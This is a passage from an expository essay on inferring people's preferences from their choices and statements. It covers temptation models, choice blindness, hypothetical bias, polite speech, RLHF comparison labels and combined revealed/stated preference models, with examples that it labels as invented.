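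They model inconsistency over time with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow only 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so if she chooses between those now, she will plan to wait for the larger sum. After 30 days, she will change her mind and take the $100.

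What such a person does depends on whether she expects the change. A naive planner assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now. A sophisticated planner knows that her future self will be tempted, and plans around it. In the formal model, both choose by the Boltzmann rule and differ only in the delay they use to predict their own later choices. The naive planner keeps counting the delay from today, while the sophisticated planner resets it to zero at each future step, as her future self will.

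Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of streets that contains a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, sets out on the shortest route to the café, but it passes a donut store and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the store.

To see why Alice gives in, suppose that donuts bring a pleasure of 10 on arrival and a regret of 8 one step later, while the café brings 2 on arrival and 8 one step later. These are invented numbers, again with k = 1. When Alice sets out, the donut store is three steps away and the café five:

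- donuts: 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9
- café: 2/6 + 8/7 = 1.5

So she heads for the café. At the door of the donut store, the café is still two steps away:

- donuts: 10/1 − 8/2 = 6
- café: 2/3 + 8/4 = 2.7

Without discounting, the café is worth 10 and the donuts 2. An observer who looked only at where Alice ate would get her preference backwards, but her route suggests that she didn't set out for donuts. The other branch of the donut store was slightly closer to where she started, so she would probably have gone there if she had wanted donuts all along.

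The algorithm considers every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, precision and type of planner, starting with uniform priors over the possible values. It infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive planner. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, since she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If Beth's detour passes a closed noodle shop, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. In that case, her walk would be little evidence of how she feels about donuts.

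In one example, a person visits a donut store twice and a café once. An observer who allows only for random error will infer that she prefers donuts. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her one visit there included a detour that is best explained as an effort to avoid temptation. The probability is higher if the observer starts out more confident that people's choices contain little random error.

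Evans and colleagues compared these results with human judgements in three experiments:

- They asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two walks, after showing them earlier trips on which the walker had gone straight to the café. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation for Beth's.
- They asked 71 others to explain one of the walks in their own words, without the earlier trips. The three types of explanation that scored highest in the model also came up most often in the answers. False beliefs and plain preferences did better than temptation, both in the model and among the judges.
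- They showed 50 people the three restaurant visits, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café.

The first two experiments are good evidence that people use such explanations. The third is much weaker, because with 50 judges, 54% is not significantly different from an even split. The share of people who give an answer also differs from the probability of that answer. If every judge had thought the café 59% likely and named the likelier option, all of them would have named the café.

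Even close agreement with people's judgements would show only that the algorithm infers preferences the way people do. People tend to assume that others act rationally, so their judgements are an imperfect standard, and Evans and colleagues call for an alternative. One option is to test the method on a chooser whose preferences somebody else has specified.

### Language models as test subjects

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three recent language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) written instructions about what to value, had them play games, and tried to recover the instructions from their moves. The 24 sets of instructions covered different mixtures of concern for the player's own money, the other player's money, equality and the environment.

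The three games put these concerns in conflict. In the first, contributing money to a common pot benefits the two players together but costs the contributor. In the second, both players risk a loss if they contribute too little between them. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds against a scripted partner. The language model knew the partner's rule, which prevented false expectations about the partner that could otherwise look like preferences.

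The choice model starts from the Boltzmann rule and adds four other departures from perfect choice. The player may discount later rounds, look only one step ahead, tend to repeat its last move, or lapse and pick at random. The probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) p_full(a) + ω p_one(a)] + ε / N

where N is the number of available actions, ε is the probability of a lapse, and ω is the probability of looking only one step ahead. The terms p_full and p_one are Boltzmann probabilities for a player who looks ahead to the end of the game and for one who looks a single step ahead. Both include the tendency to repeat moves, and discounting affects only p_full. The sizes of the weights on money, equality and the environment have to add up to one, which fixes the scale of the utilities and so separates it from the precision.

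Abels and colleagues then use Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate the preferences and the departures together. For example, a player might contribute little to the pot because it is indifferent to its partner or because it doesn't look ahead. The joint posterior gives weight to both explanations, so the estimate of the player's concern for its partner is suitably uncertain. The priors give more weight to careful planning, so an explanation that relies on error needs support from the data.

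The estimates followed the instructions fairly closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. They separated extreme positions well, but moderate ones less well. Models told to care only about reducing inequality had an average estimated weight on equality of 0.98, while intended weights on money of one third and one half both produced estimates just under a half. Models told to care only about the environment had an average estimated weight on the environment of 0.99 in the second game but only 0.42 in the third.

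A gap like the last one could mean the method failed or the language model did not follow its instructions. To find out, Abels and colleagues fixed the preferences at their intended values, re-estimated only the departures from perfect choice, and predicted moves they had held back from the estimation. These predictions were worse than those from the full method, which suggests that at least some of the gap reflects how the models played. Predictions were also worse when they estimated preferences by assuming almost perfect planning.

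Estimates from one game also helped predict play in another. They usually predicted the chosen move at least as well as a perfect planner that had been told the instructions. Standard economics questionnaires, which offer one-off choices between sums of money and other benefits, predicted play less well. Without instructions, all three models weighted the other player's payoff about as much as their own in the questionnaires, but gave it almost no weight in the games. The gap remained in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for.

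This is the most thorough recent test of joint inference, but it does not show how well the method would work on people. The language models had explicit instructions, complete rules and a partner with no secrets. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting preferences and errors together does not guarantee a unique way to separate them. They chose the list of possible errors by hand, and learning the biases from data would require further assumptions.

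### Teaching language models to update on choices

A language model can also be the observer, as when an assistant has to work out what a customer likes. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 624 simulated travellers. For each of four flight features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price), a traveller had a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a traveller. It then received the traveller's actual choice.

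There are so few possibilities that a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly. The researchers built a "Bayesian Assistant" that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 travellers and updates them after every choice. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Human participants went from 39% to 47% on a subset of the travellers. Most of the language models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, hardly improved after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models without special training often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

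Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models further in two ways. One version of each learned from conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller would choose. The other learned from conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, whose recommendations were often wrong, especially in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after one round and after five | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
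|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37%, 37% | 36%, 38% | 37%, 37% |
| Trained on correct answers | 50%, 61% | 48%, 62% | 43%, 53% |
| Trained on the Bayesian Assistant | 57%, 76% | 57%, 75% | 55%, 68% |

Training a model on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training it on answers that are always right. Nobody could know the right answer in the first round, so a model trained on right answers learns to answer with more confidence than the evidence justifies. The Bayesian Assistant's guesses depend only on what the traveller has done so far, which the model can learn to use. The training also carried over to recommending hotels and to a shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian solution would be hard to write down.

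These figures do not show whether the models formed anything like probabilities about the traveller or only learned to give similar answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained versions of Gemma to find out. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When the Assistant-trained version disagreed, it tended to favour the Assistant's second choice over its third, as an observer with slightly inaccurate probabilities would.

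The researchers also used simple statistical tools to extract the model's estimates of the traveller's preferences from its internal activity. These estimates were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's probabilities in the version trained by the Assistant than in the other version. Transferring them into the other version improved its recommendations, but they remained worse than those of the Assistant-trained version. Bayesian training therefore seems to have improved both the model's estimates and its use of them. However, conversations with more accurate internal estimates did not reliably produce recommendation probabilities closer to the Assistant's.

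The flight task is easier than real life in one respect. The simulated travellers always choose the flight with the highest utility, so the Bayesian Assistant's choice model is correct by construction. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong by replacing some of a traveller's choices with random ones. One random choice out of five made no significant difference, but with three, both trained versions agreed with the Assistant less often. Real travellers also misread departure times and book for their families, but they can tell the assistant that they hate early flights, a preference that might otherwise take many rounds of choices to establish.

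## Reading preferences from what people say

When a traveller says she hates early flights, how much an assistant learns depends on whether she would have said so even if she didn't. If people who hate early flights are nine times as likely to say so as people who don't, the assistant should multiply its odds that she hates them by nine. If both groups are equally likely to say it, the assistant learns nothing. These probabilities come from a claim model, which has to allow for speakers who don't know what they want, who want to look good or influence the listener, or who are answering a question about a situation they will never face.

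### What people know about their own preferences

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most one, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had mattered.

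In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Eight of the pairs hinted at particular answers, such as Tide for the detergent question, and on average they doubled the frequency of those answers from 10% to 20%. Students explained this answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When the researchers suggested that the words had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had, but these reports did not match the actual influence. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the words had probably affected.

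Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their judgements but guess at them, using general ideas about what tends to cause such judgements. People guess correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. If the opera lover says she stays away because of the price, she may well be right, but an acquaintance might have made the same guess. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the error rates they found are not typical of everyday life. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

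These experiments are mostly about reasons, and a person can be wrong about why she likes something without being wrong that she likes it. The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. Even if the article is right, the stockings are still a problem for the observer. The pairs were identical, so the arrangement of the table had produced the preference itself, and even a perfectly accurate report of that preference would be little help in predicting what the shopper would pick from a different table.

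People can also misreport what they used to prefer. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions. So when someone says they have always wanted something, this is weaker evidence of what they wanted in the past than it sounds.

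Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. Sauerland (2014) recounts in *This is the person you selected* that when the researchers described the procedure to participants and asked whether they would have noticed such a switch,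 most were confident that they would.

Some people who seem not to notice that their choice was switched may notice but not say so. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in which a computer switched eight of each participant's choices. Afterwards, the researchers explained what had happened and asked participants to pick out the switched pairs.

| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
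|---|---|---|
| Switches reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Switches reported at the time or afterwards | 92% | 72% |
| Share of initially unreported switches picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |

Participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on switches the participants did not report. Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a switch at the time. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had rejected.

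Knowing about the switches could have encouraged people to guess, but in the photograph experiment they wrongly picked out only about 3% of the unswitched pairs. The evidence that people noticed switches and kept quiet is therefore good for photographs. It is weaker for faces, where people never identified most of the switches they had failed to report. The computer task also differs from the original trick, in which complaining would have meant accusing the person across the table. Whether people noticed the switch matters for a claim model, because someone who knowingly goes along with it knows what she prefers and says something else.

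People also notice more switches when they know or care about the options. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites one study in which children noticed about 85% of switches between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which adults noticed almost every change to their answers about their own rule-breaking. Explanations from people who miss a switch can also be informative. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which studied investment and pension choices, 62% of these explanations still fitted the person's original preferences and 20% implied that those preferences had changed significantly. So "I hate early flights" from someone who flies every week deserves more weight than a stranger's account of why one face is prettier than another.

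### Answers that cost nothing

A person can know what she wants and still misjudge how much she would give up for it. Economists study this by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what people pay when the money is real, and they call the difference hypothetical bias.

*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, well below the factor of two or three that economists widely believed, but some ratios were much larger. Dividing every stated value by 1.35 would therefore correct a typical comparison but leave some large overstatements mostly uncorrected.

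A later meta-analysis by Schmidt and Bijmolt, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, covered 77 studies of ordinary products and found that people overstated what they would pay by about 21% on average. The bias was larger for expensive and specialist goods. An observer could use figures like these as a prior for how much a new speaker exaggerates, though it is hard to decide who counts as similar, as it is for risk preferences. A claim that she would pay $50 for an opera ticket is perhaps more like a claim about specialist goods than one about toothpaste.

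Statements about future actions have a similar problem. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions, for example to exercise or use condoms. Changing intentions, rather than only measuring them, let the researchers test whether intentions cause behaviour or whether something else affects both. On average, the interventions strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. In a 2016 review, Sheeran and Webb estimated that people carry out their intentions about half the time.

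"I'm going to exercise more" expresses a wish and makes a prediction, and the prediction can fail because the speaker forgets, becomes busy or gives in to temptation. The gap between intentions and behaviour therefore does not show that half of all stated intentions are insincere. Some of the extra intention reported in the experiments may have been insincere, though, since people who have just sat through a programme about exercise know what the researchers hope to hear. A claim model has to divide the gap between these causes. Otherwise it could wrongly infer that people who struggle to exercise do not want to, or treat every New Year's resolution as sincere.

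### Politeness and persuasion

People choose their words partly for their effect on the listener. Erica Yoon, Michael Henry Tessler, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, modelled this with the same Boltzmann rule that describes choices between goods. The options are now things to say. A speaker whose true opinion is s chooses the words w with probability proportional to exp(α U(w; s)), where α is the precision and

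U(w; s) = ω₁ ln L(s | w) + ω₂ Σ L(s′ | w) V(s′) + ω₃ ln P(φ | w) − C(w)

L(s | w) is the probability that a listener who takes the words literally would give to opinion s. The four terms are:

- accuracy, which is high when the words would lead the listener to the speaker's true opinion
- kindness, which is the average value to the listener of the opinions the words suggest, where V(s′) is the value of hearing opinion s′
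- self-presentation, which is high when the words make the speaker seem to have φ, the mixture of honesty and kindness that she wants to project
- the effort of saying the words, which is greater for longer phrases

The weights ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ show how much she cares about the first three.

Suppose a man takes a friend to the opera and asks afterwards whether she liked it. For simplicity, the example ignores self-presentation and effort, and she can only answer "I loved it", "it wasn't bad" or "I hated it". Hearing that she liked it is worth 3 to him, hearing that she didn't is worth 0, and α is 2. A candid speaker puts all her weight on accuracy, while a polite one splits it equally between accuracy and kindness. Before she answers, the man thinks she is equally likely to have liked it or not.

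| What she says | Probability that she liked it, taken literally | If she is candid | If she is polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved it" | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| "It wasn't bad" | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| "I hated it" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The numbers are invented to illustrate how the same words can support opposite conclusions. From a candid friend, "it wasn't bad" is mild evidence that she enjoyed the evening. A polite friend who enjoyed it would probably have said that she loved it, so "it wasn't bad" suggests that she didn't. If the man thinks she is equally likely to be candid or polite, the probability that she enjoyed it is 0.45. Hearing her describe other people's cooking would help him judge which she is. "I hated it" is strong evidence that she didn't enjoy it, whether she is candid or polite, because politeness gives her no reason to say it.

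Yoon and colleagues tested the model by asking people what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's performance, given the speaker's true opinion and whether she wanted to be informative, kind or both. For a bad performance, people expected a speaker with both aims to use phrases like "it wasn't terrible" more often than a speaker with only one. The study measured what people expect polite speakers to say, which is close to what a listener needs, but it didn't measure what speakers actually say.

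The formula also covers people who want to influence the listener if we let V(s′) be what the speaker gains when the listener believes s′. A buyer gains if the seller thinks she hardly wants the car, and a resident gains if the council thinks she would be heartbroken to lose the park. The speaker's true opinion s appears only in the accuracy term, so a speaker who puts no weight on accuracy chooses her words with the same probabilities whatever she thinks. The listener then learns nothing about her opinion from her claim.

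The model assumes that the speaker knows what she prefers. This is reasonable for a guest being polite about dinner, but not for the shopper with the stockings or for Harsanyi's people who have convinced themselves that they have fashionable tastes. To cover these cases, the claim model needs to include what a person believes she prefers, as a step between what she prefers and what she says.

### Asking better questions

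Instead of correcting for these distortions afterwards, researchers can try to ask questions that produce fewer of them. Choice-based conjoint surveys, also known as choice experiments, avoid asking for a price directly. They ask people to choose repeatedly between products that differ in several ways at once, such as a $40 opera ticket with a poor view and a $70 ticket with a good one. The researcher then fits a choice model of the kind used for real purchases:

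βU = a × (good view) − b × (price in dollars)

If a is 0.6 and b is 0.03, a good view is worth 0.6/0.03 = $20 to her. Choices alone cannot separate the precision β from the scale of the utilities, but this doesn't affect the ratio, because β multiplies both a and b and cancels.

The choices are still hypothetical, though, and the evidence that they reduce overstatement is mixed. Murphy and colleagues found less bias with methods based on choices. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that asking people what they would pay was more accurate than indirect methods such as conjoint surveys, contrary to a common assumption among marketing researchers. The two groups classified methods differently and studied different goods, so both may be right. A conjoint survey is probably most useful for learning how people trade off one feature against another, and less reliable for predicting whether they will buy anything.

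A more direct remedy is to make the answer count. In 1964, the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak described a procedure that rewards people for stating their true maximum price:

1. The person names the most she would pay for a ticket.
2. The researcher draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than the amount she named, she buys the ticket at that price. Otherwise, she buys nothing.

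Suppose the ticket is worth $40 to her. If she names $60 instead of $40, the result changes only when the price falls between the two, and then she pays more than the ticket is worth to her. If she names $30, she misses a bargain whenever the price falls between $30 and $40. So she does best by naming $40. The procedure works because her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays. She has to understand this, and the researcher has to have the thing for sale, so researchers can't use the procedure to find out, for example, how much she wants to live near her parents.

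When real transactions are impossible, researchers often use a "cheap talk" script, which warns people before a survey that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga reviewed 172 articles that had used such scripts, 12 of which had measured whether they work. Only three found that the script was effective, and four had mixed results. According to the review, those three studies compared stated amounts with and without a script, so they show that a warning makes people name lower prices, but not that the lower prices are closer to what they would pay. Moser and colleagues included real purchases in a study of apples. The script significantly reduced the stated value of only one attribute, and it did not close the gap between what people said they would pay and what they paid.

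Surveys can also stress that honest answers matter. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, a meta-analysis co-authored by the economist Jerrod Penn found that this reduced the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%. That figure is surprisingly high given the scripts' mixed record, and I would not expect it to hold everywhere. Someone who believes a survey will decide what happens to her local park has a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to exaggerate.

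Anonymity helps when people would otherwise distort their answers to look good. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Roger Tourangeau reported a survey that asked University of Maryland graduates about embarrassing matters, such as failed courses, that could be checked against university records. Graduates who answered online admitted to more of them, and answered more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer.

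Researchers can go further and make it impossible to tell what any one person meant. In one version of the randomised response method, each person secretly tosses a coin. She says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If a share p of the group would truthfully say yes, the expected share of yes answers is

0.5 + 0.5p

So if 60% of a group say yes to "do you only pretend to like opera?", about 20% of them are pretending. But when a member of the group says yes, the probability that she is pretending rises only from 20% to 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. The method protects the speaker by limiting what the observer learns about her, so it is better for building a prior about a group than for finding out what one of its members prefers.

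### Comparison labels as claims

Developers of AI systems collect enormous numbers of stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs or two clips of behaviour and label the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward function to these labels and train the system to score well on it. Each label is a claim, usually made by someone the result won't affect, so developers need a claim model to turn labels into rewards.

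Nearly all of this research once assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If Σr is the sum of the rewards in a clip, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(Σr₂ − Σr₁))

This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to two options. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people also care about where a clip starts and ends. They imagine one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. The scrape lowers the reward in the second clip, so the standard model predicts that people will prefer the first.

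Their alternative replaces total reward with regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − [Σr + V*(end)]

where V* is the total future reward from a situation if everything is done as well as possible from then on. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 becomes

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

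In one example, the woman is three blocks from the bakery. Reaching it is worth 10, and each block she walks subtracts 1. One clip shows her walking two blocks towards the bakery, and another shows her walking two blocks away.

| | Towards the bakery | Away from the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| V* at the start | 7 | 7 |
| V* at the end | 9 | 5 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

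A person who knows she wants the bakery is equally likely to prefer either clip under the standard model, but prefers the first with probability 0.98 under the regret model. If people label clips as the regret model predicts, an observer who assumes the standard model will look for rewards inside the first clip to explain why people prefer it, and may conclude that walking east is valuable in itself.

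Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels generated by the regret model are enough to identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The standard model does not guarantee this in several cases, including when clips are only one step long or when labels contain no random error. The researchers also collected labels from people for a simple grid task. The regret model predicted these labels better than the standard model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to better performance on the task.

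The regret model assumes that labellers can recognise good decisions, which is less plausible when they know little about the task. If luck is involved, it also assumes that they judge the decision and not the outcome, so they would call buying a lottery ticket a bad decision even if the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the researcher asks. The choice between the models matters less for some kinds of data, because they give the same probabilities when two clips start in the same situation, have predictable steps and run to the end of the task. Two complete chatbot answers to one question roughly meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but two excerpts from a long task do not.

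In 2023, Knox and colleagues showed that when people label by regret but developers assume total reward, the developers learn something closer to how good each action is compared with the best alternative. That year, Joey Hejna and colleagues used the regret model in contrastive preference learning, a method that trains a system directly on the labels without first fitting a reward function. In 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could move people's labels towards a chosen model, for instance by training people to use it or by showing them the quantity it relies on. Someone who collects labels can therefore make a claim model more accurate by changing either the model or how people answer.

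## Combining choices and claims

With a choice model and a claim model, an observer can use what someone says to settle questions that the person's choices leave open, and the reverse. Suppose a man may or may not want to smoke. The observer considers three hypotheses and gives them these priors:

- he prefers to smoke (0.4)
- he prefers not to, but has weak self-control (0.3)
- he prefers not to, and has strong self-control (0.3)

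The numbers in this example are invented. On any evening, he smokes with probability 0.9 under the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under the third.

The observer sees him smoke five evenings in a row. The probability of this is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 under the first two hypotheses and 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 under the third, which practically rules out strong self-control. The other two hypotheses now have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Their ratio is still 4 to 3, as in the prior, and another fifty evenings of smoking wouldn't change it.

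Then he says he wishes he didn't smoke. A man who prefers to smoke would say this with probability 0.3, and a man who prefers not to would say it with probability 0.8. The probability of weak self-control therefore rises from 0.43 to 0.67. But if all his friends disapprove of smoking, a contented smoker might say the same thing just as often, and the probability would stay at 0.43.

Finally, he pays to join a scheme that fines him whenever he smokes. A contented smoker would do this with probability 0.05, and a reluctant smoker with weak self-control with probability 0.4.

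| Evidence so far | Probability of weak self-control, if the claim is informative | The same, if contented smokers say it just as often |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Five evenings of smoking | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Says he wishes he didn't smoke | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Pays for the scheme | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The calculation is easier to follow in odds, which start at 3/4 for weak self-control against a preference for smoking:

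3/4 × 1 (smoking) × 8/3 (the claim) × 8 (the scheme) = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.94. If the claim is uninformative, its factor is 1 and the odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86.

Paying for the scheme is a choice, like lighting a cigarette, but it is much better evidence because its probability differs between the two hypotheses. Harsanyi relied on the same kind of evidence when he took Jack's request for medical help as a sign that Jack really preferred to quit. Turning the scheme down would be much weaker evidence, because most reluctant smokers would turn it down too. After an informative claim, it would lower the probability of weak self-control only from 0.67 to 0.56.

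The figure of 0.4 depends on how well reluctant smokers know themselves. A naive planner, like Alice before she passes the donut store, expects to stop without help and sees no reason to pay. If most reluctant smokers are naive and only 10% would join, the final probability is 0.80 instead of 0.94. The figure of 0.05 could be too low, because the disapproving friends who make a contented smoker say he wants to quit might also talk him into joining. If his claim is uninformative, raising his probability of joining from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the result from 0.86 to 0.60. The same motive can distort both a person's choices and his claims, so the observer has to allow for it in the models of both.

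When the evidence leaves the prior ratio unchanged, the observer's conclusion depends heavily on whom they compare the man with. Harsanyi contrasts an ordinary drug addict with a patient dying of a painful disease who has become addicted to painkillers. Both take a drug every day, but the patient has much less reason to stop, so an observer should start with a higher probability that he wants to continue. Even a sensible prior can be wrong about an individual. Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, and an observer could have learned this only from what he said and did.

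### Counting the same evidence twice

Choices and claims stop being independent evidence when people talk to justify what they have done.

Suppose the man lights a cigarette in front of a friend and says he smokes because he enjoys it. Over all the occasions when the subject comes up, contented smokers say this with probability 0.7 and reluctant ones with probability 0.2. But a reluctant smoker who has just lit a cigarette in company has a reason to explain himself, and he might say it with probability 0.6. The claim then multiplies the odds that the man prefers to smoke by only 0.7/0.6, and the probability rises from 0.57 to 0.61. An observer who used the figures for all occasions would multiply the odds by 3.5 and wrongly raise the probability to 0.82.

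The general remedy is to let the claim model depend on what the person did:

P(choices, claims | U, T) = P(choices | U, T) × P(claims | choices, U, T)

The mistake gets worse with repetition. If the man gives the same excuse on five evenings, an observer who treats each one as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 3.5⁵, or about 525, and becomes almost certain that he prefers to smoke. If the excuse is a habit, hearing it five times gives little more evidence than hearing it once. Even a sincere excuse can mislead, because people can come to believe their own justifications, as did the students who wrote essays against their opinions.

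### Real and hypothetical journeys

Transport planners have combined choices and claims for decades to forecast how many people will use a service that does not exist yet. Records of real journeys show what people do when they have to pay. But fast trains usually cost more than slow ones, so it is hard to tell from the records how much travellers care about speed and how much about price. A survey can vary speed and price separately and describe a train that nobody has built, but respondents do not have to pay for the option they choose.

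Around 1990, the transport researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to fit a single model to both kinds of data. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied it to people's choice of transport between cities. In a simple version, the probability of choosing option j is

- in real life, proportional to exp(b₁ × time + b₂ × price + aⱼ)
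- in the survey, proportional to exp(μ(b₁ × time + b₂ × price + cⱼ))

The weights b₁ and b₂ are the same for the survey answers and the real choices. The terms aⱼ and cⱼ stand for everything else that attracts people to option j. They can differ, so the model can allow for people being more enthusiastic about a new train in a survey than when they actually travel. The scale parameter μ is the precision of the survey answers relative to that of the real choices. Researchers cannot separate precision from the size of the weights using one set of choices, but they can compare the precision of two sets that share the same weights.

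Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the survey alone gives weights of −1.2 per hour and −0.06 per dollar, and the real journeys alone give −0.6 and −0.03. In both cases an hour is worth $20 to people, so they are making the same trade-off. The survey weights are twice as large (μ = 2) because real choices also depend on luggage, weather and other things the planner does not observe, which makes them look noisier.

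Ignoring the difference in scale would distort the forecast. If 30% of travellers take the train and the fare falls by $10, the real-life weights predict that the share will rise to 37%, and the survey weights predict 44%. Adjusting the scale would not be enough if the weights from real journeys had been −0.6 per hour and −0.01 per dollar, because an hour would then be worth $60 in real life and $20 in the survey. No value of μ can reconcile those values, and a planner who pooled the data anyway would hide a disagreement between what people say and what they do.

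Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada report that their method accurately reproduced observed totals. This is encouraging, but reproducing known totals is easier than predicting how many people will use a new service.

Here too, the same evidence can be counted twice. Someone who drives to work may choose the car in a survey to be consistent, so some later models let a person's stated choices depend on her actual choice. Surveys also ask each person many questions, and the same individual traits affect all her answers. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, criticise a popular shortcut for estimating the scale, partly because it treats repeated answers from one person as coming from different people.

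Claims can also be about something other than preferences. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, add travellers' ratings of a service to the model. If someone avoids the train, a low comfort rating suggests she thinks the train is uncomfortable, which is different from not caring about comfort.

### Asking people what they expect

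Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists cannot separate beliefs from wants with choices alone and should ask people what they expect.

One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half. Many economists took this as evidence that proposers care about fairness, but a selfish proposer might also offer half if she expected the responder to refuse less. Manski considers two motives, selfishness and fairness, and three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. His fair proposer tries to maximise the product of the two players' payoffs.

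| Chance that the responder accepts | Offer by a selfish proposer | Offer by a fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Rises from 0% at $0 to 100% at $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

For example, a selfish proposer with the last belief thinks the responder will accept an offer of c dollars with probability c/10. She expects to get (10 − c) × c/10 dollars, which is highest at c = 5.

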